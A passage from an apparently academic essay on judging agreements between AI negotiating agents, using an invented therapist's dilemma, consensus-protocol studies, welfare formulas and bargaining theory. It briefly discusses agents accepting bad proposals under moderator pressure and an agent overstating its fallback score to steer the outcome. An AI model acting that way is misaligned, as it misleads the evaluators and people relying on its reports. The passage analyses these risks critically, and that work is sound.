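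Contractualists can reply that people who disagree about an outcome often agree about how to reach it. A and B might both accept that neither may lie, even though they disagree about whether to report the client. Scanlon's defenders can add that the strength of an objection depends on how it compares with everyone else's, and that the test provides this comparison. The first reply works well for rules against lies and threats, but less well for rules about who may take part and what happens without a deal, because these can largely determine the outcome and the parties know it.

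### A settlement worth having whoever is right

A *modus vivendi* is an arrangement that lets people live together although they still disagree. Each side only has to prefer it to conflict. The usual example is a treaty between two hostile states, each of which would break it if the balance of power changed. In his 1985 essay *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls looks for a firmer agreement, based on a public conception of justice that is as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines, so that people could support it on principle.

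A settlement that the parties accept out of necessity is attractive to an evaluator, who doesn't have to decide which side is right. Rawls objected that such a settlement is unstable because it depends on the parties' relative strength. Its terms may also simply reflect who was stronger. Defenders such as the political philosopher John Gray reply that when people disagree deeply about values, peaceful coexistence may be the best they can hope for. The settlement could also become more stable over time, since Rawls himself thought that people might come to support on principle what they had first accepted out of necessity.

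If agreement is valuable because it prevents conflict, its value depends on what would have happened without it and on how long it lasts, and an agreement rate measures neither. Two language models that fail to agree just stop writing, rather than going to war as two states might, so any benefit must come from what the deal changes for people outside the conversation. For the therapist, this means comparing V with a ruling by the ethics committee and checking a month later whether the client has confessed.

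### Terms that nobody should accept

Avishai Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) defends most compromises, including many that sacrifice some justice for peace. The exception is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human. Margalit calls such a compromise rotten and thinks we should avoid it whatever the consequences. One of the book's examples is the compromise over slavery in the United States Constitution. Enslaved people had no part in making it, and the consent of everyone who negotiated it did not excuse it.

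Margalit writes about regimes, so a deal to leave one innocent person in prison would not be rotten in this strict sense, but it has the same structure. If A and B both agreed to stay silent, they would harm the prisoner and still raise the agreement rate. A protocol that makes agents less willing to refuse could therefore raise the rate and make the outcomes worse.

But someone has to decide which terms are intolerable, and an evaluator without a ground truth seems unable to make that judgment. This problem is partly answered by the fact that people need to agree on much less to set a minimum than to rank everything above it. People who cannot say whether V or N is better can still rule out framing a second innocent person to free the first. But A and B may also disagree about the minimum, since B might regard silence as intolerable and A might say the same about reporting the client.

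Others object to the words "whatever the cost", because refusing a rotten compromise may leave its victims no better off. Slavery, for example, would have continued in the southern states without the constitutional compromise. Margalit's defenders can reply that taking part in a cruelty is different from failing to prevent it, though this is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges agreements only by their results.

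### Models that make the same mistakes

Whether agreement among AI agents is evidence of a right answer depends partly on whether they make mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main test had 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct.

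Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth by dividing the number of models, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not bring the total above 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9% of these answers were correct. If the models had made their errors independently, 99.99% would have been correct.

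The pattern is similar in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority verdict of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

Agreement among copies of one model is a more extreme case. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when researchers sample one model many times, the majority settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a model chooses V in 60% of runs, a thousand runs will almost certainly produce a majority for V. That majority reflects the model's tendency to choose V and provides very little evidence about the therapist's duty.

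Different prompts can help somewhat. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at city council meetings in three runs, each with different examples or context. The runs were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so the different prompts gained one percentage point over the best run, out of a possible seven or eight. Assigning opposed values to A and B may also make them less alike, but they were still copies of one model, whose designers had trained it to reach agreement.

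Nobody can repeat Kohli's calculation for the therapist's dilemma, because counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking at how often a panel splits. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two of them will be on each side in about 61% of cases. A panel of 20 that almost never splits on hard questions is therefore probably not independent. Easy questions or advisers of unequal accuracy could also explain the lack of splits, and an evaluator would have to rule these out first. Still, on a question that divides thoughtful people, near-unanimity among AI agents should make an evaluator more suspicious.

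### A persona's consent

If agreement is supposed to make an outcome right, independence doesn't matter, but who agrees does. Rawls points out that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. We cannot take money from one gambler and give it to another just because a series of fair bets could have had the same result. Similarly, a prisoner has not agreed to V just because a language model instructed to pursue justice for the prisoner agreed to it.

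Agents A and B also lose nothing under any option, while the therapist may lose a career and the prisoner may lose years of life. A contractualist would require that the agents freely decided to take part, and they did not, since the designers wrote their values and started the conversation.

Levine and colleagues treat simulated bargaining as one of several ways to approximate a real agreement with fewer resources. Others include following established rules and asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They recommend choosing among these based on how much accuracy a case needs, and they think actual bargaining between people is especially important in new situations with many parties. On this view, a deal between two personas is a prediction of what the people concerned would agree to. The prediction may be good, but the personas' agreement does not show that it is.

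### How a protocol raised consensus from 6% to 95%

*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) shows how much an agreement rate can depend on the protocol. Groups of three agents debated moral dilemmas. One agent spoke for the person with formal authority to decide, one for the person most affected, and one for a third party. Before the debate, each agent wrote a first-person account that named the narrator and everyone with a stake, traced the consequences of each action, stated what was uncertain, and committed to a decision. The agents then exchanged rebuttals and restated their positions.

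Cooper and Velásquez compared four versions of the protocol on the same five dilemmas, including one about a whistleblower at a drug company and one about an engineer of self-driving cars. For the full protocol, they planned ten debates on each dilemma with each of two models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o, or 100 debates in all.

| What the agents could do | Debates with full consensus |
|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
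| Propose new actions, with a moderator looking for a synthesis | 9% |
| Accept the moderator's synthesis, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| Vote yes or no on a proposal that merges the requested changes | 95% |

With the open list, agents proposed new actions in 73% of their final statements. The moderator found a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents rarely settled on it by themselves. When the moderator presented the synthesis, no agent rejected it, but no debate reached full consensus because each agent wanted a different change. The moderator then wrote a single proposal that addressed an average of 2.98 out of 3 requests. In the final vote, the agents cast 242 of 246 votes in favour, and 78 of 82 debates were unanimous.

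In the therapist's dilemma, the therapist might ask that nobody name the client, the prisoner might ask for a deadline, and the client might ask for a lawyer. A moderator could combine these requests into a plan that gives the client a lawyer and 30 days to come forward, after which the lawyer notifies the authorities without naming the client. This plan may be better than V or N, but its quality depends largely on the moderator.

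Cooper and Velásquez take the final votes to show that the agents revised their positions once the moderator had met their objections. That is possible, but the last step both merged the requests and removed the option of accepting with changes, which every agent had been using. The agents did not take a yes-or-no vote on the original synthesis in any of the four versions, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a better proposal and how much from the lack of a middle option.

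The 95% also leaves out 18 of the 100 planned debates, in which the moderator produced no synthesis and there was no vote. If we count them as failures, the rate is 78%, still far above 9%. But five dilemmas are a small sample, and repeating each one does not make the sample larger. Cooper and Velásquez give a confidence interval of 88% to 98%, which covers uncertainty about more votes like these but not about how the protocol would do on other dilemmas.

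Cooper and Velásquez ran the protocol on 30 everyday dilemmas, once with each of two models. Of the 60 debates, 22 reached three-way agreement before the final vote and 35 of the remaining 38 were unanimous in that vote, so 57 of 60, or 95% again, ended in agreement. They report "combined convergence" of 100%, which apparently includes the three debates that were not unanimous. No real stakeholders took part in any debate, and Cooper and Velásquez write in their ethics statement that convergence of this kind "is not stakeholder consent".

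### Agreement that nobody asked for

Some agents converge even when no moderator pushes them to. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, debate 362 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. One copy played an analyst who sought truth, and the other played an ethicist who sought to persuade. The moderator was neutral, and nobody told the agents to agree.

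Reza turned each agent's final position into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the two lists. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. The scores varied about as much on contentious topics as on others.

It is unclear how much agreement this represents. Such measures respond to subject matter as well as opinion, so "the therapist should report the client" and "the therapist should not report the client" may score as very similar. The agents' arguments did become more alike after the first round, which suggests some real convergence, but the agents could also have been narrowing the debate to their main point of disagreement. The way agreement was measured may also explain why Reza's agents appear to agree so readily while Cooper and Velásquez's agents reached full consensus in only 6% of their first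 debates, since similar positions are much easier to reach than a shared choice of action.

In a second experiment, Reza told two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, to be contrarian and had them debate 100 topics. With a neutral moderator, their final positions varied widely. With a consensus-building moderator, the scores shifted towards agreement and fewer debates scored very low, but the agents' reported confidence and effort did not change. Again, the moderator affected how much the agents agreed, though these are only two models and newer ones may behave differently.

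An agreement rate therefore measures the protocol at least as much as the agreement. The dilemmas, models and stakeholders' interests were the same when the rate was 9% as when it was 95%. A company advertising an AI mediator could get whichever figure it preferred by changing how the final vote was run.

### Comparing rates under a fixed protocol

An agreement rate is more useful for comparisons in which only one thing changes. If the evaluator keeps the dilemmas, moderator, time limit, speaking order, voting rule and definition of agreement the same, any difference in the rate must come from the one thing that changed or from chance.

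Sarker and colleagues did this with trust scores, which told each agent how reliable the other parties had been in earlier games. In one of their settings, Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement in 35.5% of games when agents had the scores but no advice on using them. With the same scores and explicit advice, the rate rose to 66.0%. To check whether the advice alone was responsible, they gave it to agents whose scores were all fixed at 0.5, and the rate was 49.0%. The comparison shows that agents can fail to use information they have. In these games, the missed agreements can be counted as a loss because every game contained a deal that would have satisfied all the honest parties. In a moral dispute, some of the extra agreements might be ones an agent should have refused.

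Cooper and Velásquez also report a comparison in which only the agents' prompt changed. It covered 30 everyday dilemmas and two models. The merged proposal and final vote worked as before, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the moderator. Agents reached full consensus in 52% of debates when they wrote first-person accounts, 63% when they were just told to think step by step, and 32% when another model had rewritten the step-by-step prompt to cover more stakeholders and uncertainties. With 60 debates per prompt, the gap between 52% and 63% could be due to chance. But agents evidently did not need to write first-person accounts to reach consensus often, and telling them to consider more people may even have made consensus less common. If so, the lower rate could be a sign that those agents were more careful.

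Consensus rates can also show which disputes are hard to settle. Cooper and Velásquez compared two moderator models on the original five dilemmas, using GPT-5.4-nano for the agents. With either moderator, three of the dilemmas ended in consensus every time they reached a vote. The whistleblower dilemma ended in consensus in 7 of 10 debates with one moderator and 8 of 10 with the other, and the engineer's dilemma in 9 of 10 and 6 of 10, respectively. In the main experiment, the four votes against proposals came from agents who stood to lose from them, including one who spoke for a future pedestrian. A reviewer could reasonably start with these cases.

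When a protocol produces agreement almost every time, a refusal is more informative than an acceptance. Suppose agents accept 99% of good proposals and 95% of bad ones. An acceptance is barely more likely for a good proposal than for a bad one, but a refusal is five times as likely for a bad one. An evaluator could estimate how often agents accept bad proposals by having the moderator propose something both sides would consider wrong, such as framing a second innocent person, and counting how many agents vote for it.

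## Can welfare and efficiency be computed when the parties hold different values?

To judge how good an agreement is, and not only whether the parties reached one, an evaluator can try to score it. Economists do this with a *welfare function*, a formula that combines the parties' scores for a deal into one number. Combining the scores is easy, but a point for confidentiality and a point for justice may not be in the same unit.

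Efficiency avoids that problem, but it cannot be used to choose between the options in the therapist's dilemma. The options are S (stay silent), V (press the client to disclose voluntarily), N (notify the authorities through a lawyer) and R (report the client). In that order, their invented scores are 10, 7, 4 and 0 for agent A, and 0, 5, 7 and 10 for agent B. Switching from any option to another helps one agent and hurts the other, so all four are Pareto-efficient. To choose among them, an evaluator has to weigh A's losses against B's gains.

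### Three welfare formulas

Let u_A and u_B be the two agents' scores for a deal, and d_A and d_B their scores for the fallback.

- Utilitarian sum: u_A + u_B
- Nash product: (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)
- Maximin: the smaller of u_A and u_B

The evaluator calculates the product for every option and selects the option with the highest one. The product only makes sense for options that leave neither agent below the fallback, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose the therapist told a friend about the confession and the friend did nothing. This would betray the client without helping the prisoner, so both agents might score it 0, which is 3 below the fallback. Its product would be (−3) × (−3) = 9, which would rank it above V, whose product is 8.

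*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a formula that links all three rules through a parameter α, which measures aversion to inequality. In the standard form, the evaluator calculates x^(1 − α) / (1 − α) for each party, where x is the party's score or its gain over the fallback, and adds the results. (The paper's printed version omits the division, so it would favour the worst deals whenever α is above 1.) When α is 0, this is the plain sum. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the evaluator adds the logarithms of x instead, which ranks deals in the same order as multiplying the x values. As α rises further, the worse-off party counts for more, until only that party matters and the rule becomes maximin.

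Only V and N leave both agents above the fallback. V gives A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 2, while N gives A 1 and B 4. V scores higher at every value of α. But if each of B's points counted double, the gains would be 4 and 4 for V and 1 and 8 for N. N would then score higher at α = 0, by 9 to 8, and V would score higher when α was above about 0.31. In this example, the choice of unit affects the result at least as much as the attitude to inequality does.

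### What changes when the scale changes

Utility theory, which defines scores through gambles, allows us to double B's scores. A's score of 7 for V means that A is indifferent between V and a gamble with a 70% chance of S, which A scores at 10, and a 30% chance of R, which A scores at 0. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) explains that an agent's scores still represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant to them, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. The table shows how doubling one agent's scores or changing the fallback affects the three rules. A dash marks an option that leaves an agent below the fallback.

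| Option | Sum | Sum, B doubled | Sum, A doubled | Lowest score | Lowest score, A doubled | Product, fallback 3 and 3 | Product, fallback 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| V | 12 | 17 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| N | 11 | 18 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| R | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Selected | V | R | S | V | N | V | N |

Doubling B's scores gives R the highest sum, and doubling A's gives S the highest sum. Neither party's preferences have changed, only the assumption about how much B's points are worth compared with A's. V has the highest sum as long as one of B's points is worth between 0.6 and 1.4 of A's. Below that range the highest sum belongs to S, where the therapist stays silent, and above it to R, where the therapist reports the client. An evaluator who adds the scores without discussing how their points compare has therefore taken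 a position on the dilemma.

Doubling A's scores changes the maximin choice from V to N because it changes who is worse off under N. Originally that was A, with 4 points. After the doubling, A has 8 and B has 7, so the worse-off agent does better under N than under V, where B still has 5. Adding 3 points to each of A's scores also changes the choice to N, although it leaves the order of the sums unchanged.

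The product is highest for V on any scale, because doubling B's scores also doubles B's fallback and so doubles every product. But it is highest for N if the fallback is 0 for A and 4 for B. This could happen if the ethics committee, which rules when the agents cannot agree, always orders therapists to report but takes a year to do so. Without an agreement, A would lose everything it wants to protect, while B would get much of what it wants a year late, so B could hold out for more. Neither agent has changed its mind about V or N, and someone who thinks the committee's policy is wrong could reasonably object that it shouldn't affect which compromise is best.

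### A common unit for moral views

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under risk and respect any preference all its members share, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not identify the weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out, and resolving the therapist's dilemma depends on them.

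Harsanyi thought that we can often estimate how one person's utility compares with another's. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This compares how much utility each friend would gain, and maximising the sum of utilities requires only comparisons of such differences. Maximin requires comparing levels of utility to establish who is worse off. Critics such as the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that either kind of comparison is meaningful, because we have no direct access to other people's minds. Harsanyi replies that people's circumstances and psychology determine how much satisfaction they get. We know little about the laws governing this and will make mistakes, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. Harsanyi grants that some comparisons may be impossible, such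 as judging how much pleasure other people take in a very esoteric form of abstract art.

This reply helps us compare the therapist's loss of a career with the prisoner's loss of years of freedom. It helps much less with agents A and B, because the values they represent, confidentiality and justice, are not people and get no satisfaction from anything. Replacing the two values with the welfare of the people involved would settle the dispute in favour of a particular moral view. A might hold that the therapist should keep the secret even if doing so makes everyone worse off.

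Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how someone should act who is unsure which moral theory is true. One answer is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means scoring each option by each theory, weighting the scores by one's confidence in the theories, and choosing the option with the highest total. This requires a common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows that using a case on which two theories agree to set that unit can produce inconsistent conversion rates. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while one version of prioritarianism adds up the square roots of people's lifetime well-being, so that gains for the worse off count for more. On both theories, saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one person as equally valuable on both. Suppose each year of life counts as one unit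 of well-being. If the person has lived 16 years and would live 9 more, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. If the person has lived 64 years and would live 9 more, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, is more optimistic and argues that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to support a comparison. If A and B agreed on how bad it would be to endanger the client's life, for example, they could measure everything else against that, provided their other points of agreement did not imply a different exchange rate.

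Another approach rescales each theory's scores to give every theory an equal say. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options according to each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. The therapist's scores already have this form, since both sets run from 0 to 10. Cosentino and colleagues did something similar with their car sales. They divided each side's gain by the largest gain it could have had, then added the two results and called the sum "social welfare". The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that the choice of best and worst is arbitrary, and that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend equal say as a guide to action when theories can't be compared, but they would equalise the variance of the scores instead of the range. On the therapist's scores, both methods select V.

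Both methods depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add the option of publishing the client's entire therapy file, which A scores at −10 and B at 10. Nobody should choose it, because B is equally happy with R and A much prefers R. But A's scores now range from −10 to 10, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 halves the weight of A's preferences among the other options. R then gets the highest total, at 1.5 against 1.35 for V. Equalising variances also selects R. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar case. A grant-maker receives an absurd application to inject rats with random chemicals, and this changes how the sensible applications compare. They suggest rescaling over the efficient options only, which would make V the winner again here.

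Peitler and Schlag think it is reasonable for a comparison of two options to depend to some extent on other options. They discuss an example in which four of five children prefer x to y because each gets 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child will die under x and recover under y. We can't tell from the children's rankings of x and y how small the first four children's gains are. We can see that only by considering other possibilities, such as one of those four dying instead. Peitler and Schlag prove that one set of axioms leads to rescaling over the available options and another leads to rescaling over all possible options in the setting. An evaluator still has to decide which options count as possible, including whether publishing the file does.

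### Moving the choice into the fallback

Bargaining theory seems to avoid the need for a common unit. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing negotiating agents, calls the theory the "game-theoretic ground truth against which negotiated outcomes can be judged". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists four conditions that only the Nash product satisfies. The deal must be efficient. If the parties' situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The rule's choice must not change when options it did not select are removed, or when either party's scores are rescaled.

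Nash's proof begins by choosing the scales, which are free, so that the deal with the highest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No other deal can then give them a total gain of more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually led to the first deal and occasionally to the other would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest. All possible deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region where total gains are at most 2. If every point in that region were available, efficiency and symmetry would require a gain of 1 each. Removing the unavailable points does not change this choice, so the deal with the highest product is the solution.

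In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small items such as a book, a ball and a pen. The product rule gives Bill a gain of 12 points on his own scale and Jack a gain of 5 on his. Nash calls both scales arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better.

What the theory does need is a fallback. In a trade this is usually a fact: if Bill and Jack do not agree, they keep what they have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied the product to moral theories, treating each as a bargainer and giving it an exponent equal to one's confidence in it. They found no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, only several candidates for the role. On the therapist's scores, with equal confidence in A's and B's views, these lead to different results:

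- If the fallback is the worst score each view gives to any efficient option, it is 0 for both, and V wins with 35 against 28 for N.
- If it is a coin toss between each view's favourite option, it is worth 5 to both. V is then the only option that leaves neither view worse off, and B gains nothing from it.
- If it is doing nothing, the therapist stays silent. A already has its 10 points, so there is no room for a deal.

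An evaluator can also choose a fallback without noticing. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues multiplied the parties' points in the six-party construction games without first subtracting each party's minimum, which amounts to setting every fallback at zero. When two agents negotiate for a real therapist, the ethics committee's likely ruling is a better fallback, since it is what would happen if they failed to agree. But the result is then a compromise between A and B given the committee's power, and the moral authority of that compromise depends partly on the committee's.

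### Should moral theories add or bargain?

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by their votes would decide the outcome, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins. This method doesn't require comparing the theories' scores, because a theory's influence depends only on how many delegates it has.

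Newberry and Ord argue that adding up scores tends to favour extreme options and can miss a compromise whatever the weights. Option N, for example, has a higher sum than V only if one of B's points is worth more than 1.5 of A's, and a higher sum than R only if it is worth less than about 1.33. No exchange rate meets both conditions, so N never has the highest sum of the four options.

Someone who favours adding the scores could reply that N should lose because it is inefficient if lotteries are allowed. A lottery with a 4/7 chance of V and a 3/7 chance of R gives A the same average score as N, 4 points, and gives B slightly more, 7.14 instead of 7. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who prefers a discreet notice through a lawyer to a 43% chance of exposing the client, though that person may simply think N's scores are too low.

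Lotteries are also a problem for the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. The product can justify splitting the money, which many people in this position want to do. But it is calculated from an option's average scores, so tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum scores as highly as splitting it, and most people who want to split the money would not be just as happy with the coin toss. In the therapist's dilemma with a fallback of 0 and 4, a lottery with a 60% chance of V and a 40% chance of R has average scores of 4.2 and 7, so its product is 12.6, higher than N's 12.

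Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the product's verdict depends on how we divide up decisions. Suppose someone has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The money decision matters far more under one theory, and the killing decision matters far more under the other. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, with equal weights, the product recommends a coin toss for both. If they bargain over both together, each decision can be settled in favor of the theory under which it matters more. Similarly, A and B might reach one result for this therapist and another if they were negotiating a policy for all therapists. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament has a related problem. Taking decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks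 below some other series, and taking them all at once is too complicated to be practical.

The best argument for bargaining is that it limits *fanaticism*, where an improbable theory determines the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. If B multiplied its scores by a million, B would in effect decide which option had the highest sum, but the option with the highest product would stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that the product is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but show that an improbable theory can still determine the decision under some fallbacks. They also doubt that fanaticism is always a mistake. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that adding scores, with suitable rescaling, was better than bargaining. Their journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

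Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version of bargaining between moral theories in which each theory's representative gets a share of a person's resources. This suggests a natural fallback, in which each representative spends its own share if they reach no deal. That seems promising for a charity budget, but a therapist's decision about whether to report a client can't be divided into shares.

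### Values that have no price

All three formulas assume that a large enough gain for one agent, or a high enough chance of it, can make up for a loss. Under many moral views, some losses cannot be offset this way. For example, A might hold that a therapist must never reveal a confidence, whatever the benefit.

Zhu and colleagues give deal breakers in their business exercises a score of minus infinity. This works well when some options remain acceptable to both agents. If A can never accept R and B can never accept S, for example, they can still bargain over V and N. But suppose A's duty also forbids N, because it reveals what the client said, and V, because it uses therapy to extract a confession, while B's duty still forbids S. Every option then scores minus infinity for one of the agents. The sum and the lowest score are therefore minus infinity for all four options, and neither rule can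 rank them. If the committee might order a report, A's fallback is also minus infinity, because any chance of an infinite loss makes the average infinitely bad. A's gain from R, N or V would then be minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined.

Nash's theory excludes such values. It assumes that if someone prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good to them as the second. There may be no such gamble for A, because even a tiny chance of betraying the client would be unacceptable.

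An evaluator could use a very large negative number instead. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) suggests that an absolute prohibition on torture might get a negative score ten times as large as the one a consequentialist would give. But large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. If B scores silence at −1,000, then a 1% chance that V ends in silence, because the client refuses to disclose, lowers B's expected score for V by about 10 points, which is as much as A's whole range. At −100, the same chance would lower it by only about 1 point, so whoever picks the number largely decides whether V is acceptable.

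Rescaling does not solve this. If we convert B's scores to run from 0 to 1, silence gets 0, and V, N and R get 0.995, 0.997 and 1. Because B's strict duty puts silence so far below the other options, B can still block silence but has almost no influence on the choice among the other three. V then wins easily because A prefers it.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that strict duties face a problem whenever there is uncertainty. A duty that forbids any risk of a breach is absurdly demanding, since a therapist could not keep notes that someone might steal, while a duty that forbids only acts that are certain to breach it hardly ever applies. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a common reply, which is to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But if we ignore chances below 1%, two separate acts that each carry a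 0.6% risk are both permissible, yet doing both carries a risk of about 1.2% and is forbidden. Huemer regards such cases as paradoxical. A defender could apply the limit to a whole plan rather than to each act, but would have to say where one plan ends and another begins.

An evaluator can avoid making up a numerical weight for a strict duty by treating it as a constraint. The evaluator removes the options that the duty forbids and scores only the rest. If no options are left, the evaluator can report that the two values, as the agents understand them, allow no compromise.

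### Who writes the scores?

In a moral dispute, where no designer has fixed the scores, an evaluator might ask a language model to write them, but the agents' instructions may give the model very little to go on. One of the personas that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used in training puts personal gain and convenience "above all else", and another treats speed as the most critical measure of success. These instructions give each persona's top priority but not how much of it the agent would give up for something else. Taken literally, they allow no trade-offs. A model scoring deals for such a persona would have to invent its own basis for giving one deal a 4 and another a 7.

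If one model writes the scores for both agents, it also decides how the two values compare, so the welfare score reflects that model's moral outlook. If each agent writes its own scores, it can exaggerate. Under the sum, an agent that uses a scale from 0 to 20 has twice the influence of one that uses 0 to 10. The product removes this advantage but rewards an agent for overstating how good its fallback is. If B claims that deadlock is worth 4.5 points instead of 3, V's product falls to 2 and N's to 2.5, so B gets N, the option it prefers.

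Zhu and colleagues can check whether a model calculates its payoff correctly, because their exercises have exact payoff functions. When a model makes up the scores itself, an evaluator can check only whether they are consistent. For example, A should be indifferent between V and the gamble with a 70% chance of silence, and its scores should stay the same when the options appear in a different order. Passing these tests would show that the scores are stable, which is necessary for using them but does not make them right.

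Fixing the scores in advance can also hide a better deal. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* analyses two agents who start out dividing what they treat as a single good and later learn to distinguish two aspects of it. In the extreme case, where their interests turn out to be fully complementary, the Nash solution moves from giving each agent half of the good to giving each everything it values. A might likewise discover during the conversation that it cares about hiding the client's identity but not about hiding the fact that someone else confessed, and scores fixed beforehand would not reflect that distinction.

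### Checks that need no exchange rate

An evaluator can still detect dominated (not Pareto-efficient) deals using only each agent's own ranking. If A and B both prefer a version of V in which the client first gets a lawyer, then plain V is dominated, no matter how A's points convert into B's. Telling a friend who does nothing is also dominated, because both agents rank it below V. But the check can miss a dominated deal if nobody has thought of the better option.

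An evaluator can also detect deals that leave an agent below its fallback. This check rules out S and R on any scale, but the evaluator cannot use the agents' rankings to choose between V and N. Each agent must also compare a definite deal with an uncertain ruling, so an agent that misjudges the committee may reject a good deal or accept a bad one.

Zhu and colleagues' measure of efficiency, a deal's total gain as a share of the largest possible total gain, does depend on how each party's points are scaled. Counting only deals that both parties prefer to their fallbacks, V is 100% efficient and N is 83%. If B's points count double, N is 100% efficient and V is 89%. Adding the parties' gains is reasonable for a job offer with payoffs in money, but in the therapist's dilemma it again requires a common unit for the two parties' values.

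Szabo and Modgil raise a problem even for the rule against dominated options. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient from a burning hospital during a military blockade. The robot cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil would give the utilitarian view less weight for saving the insulin, but not for saving the patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the utilitarian view scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, and a duty-based view scores them at 2 and 1. Both views favour the insulin. But if the utilitarian view gets a weight of 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, and the duty-based view gets the rest, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so the robot should save the patient.

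This reversal happens because the scores for one option are less reliable than those for the other. An evaluator who finds a dominated deal should check whether the agents predicted the results of both deals equally reliably. If A and B both prefer a version of V to plain V only because they assume a lawyer would persuade the client to confess, they may be wrong about the client, and plain V may not be dominated.

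## What counts as a fair compromise, and fair to whom?

In the invented scores for the therapist's dilemma, voluntary disclosure (V) puts agent A 4 points above its fallback and agent B 2 points above its own. Notifying the authorities through a lawyer (N) puts A 1 point above and B 4. Both options divide the gains unevenly, and which is fairer depends on the standard of fairness.

### Four standards of fairness

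| Standard | What it asks for | What the evaluator must know | V or N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Each party gains the same amount over its fallback | The fallbacks, and a common unit for the gains | V is closer |
| Equal concessions | Each party gives up the same share of the gain it could have hoped for | The fallbacks, and each party's best realistic deal | V is closer |
| Freedom from envy | No party prefers another's share to its own | Who gets what, and how each party values every share | No answer |
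| Protection of the worst-off | The worst-off party does as well as possible | Who is worst off, on a common scale | V |

V's lead depends on how A's scores are scaled. Doubling them switches the maximin choice to N and makes N's gains (2 and 4) more equal than V's (8 and 2). Equal concessions avoids this problem by comparing fractions, but someone has to decide what each agent could realistically have hoped for.

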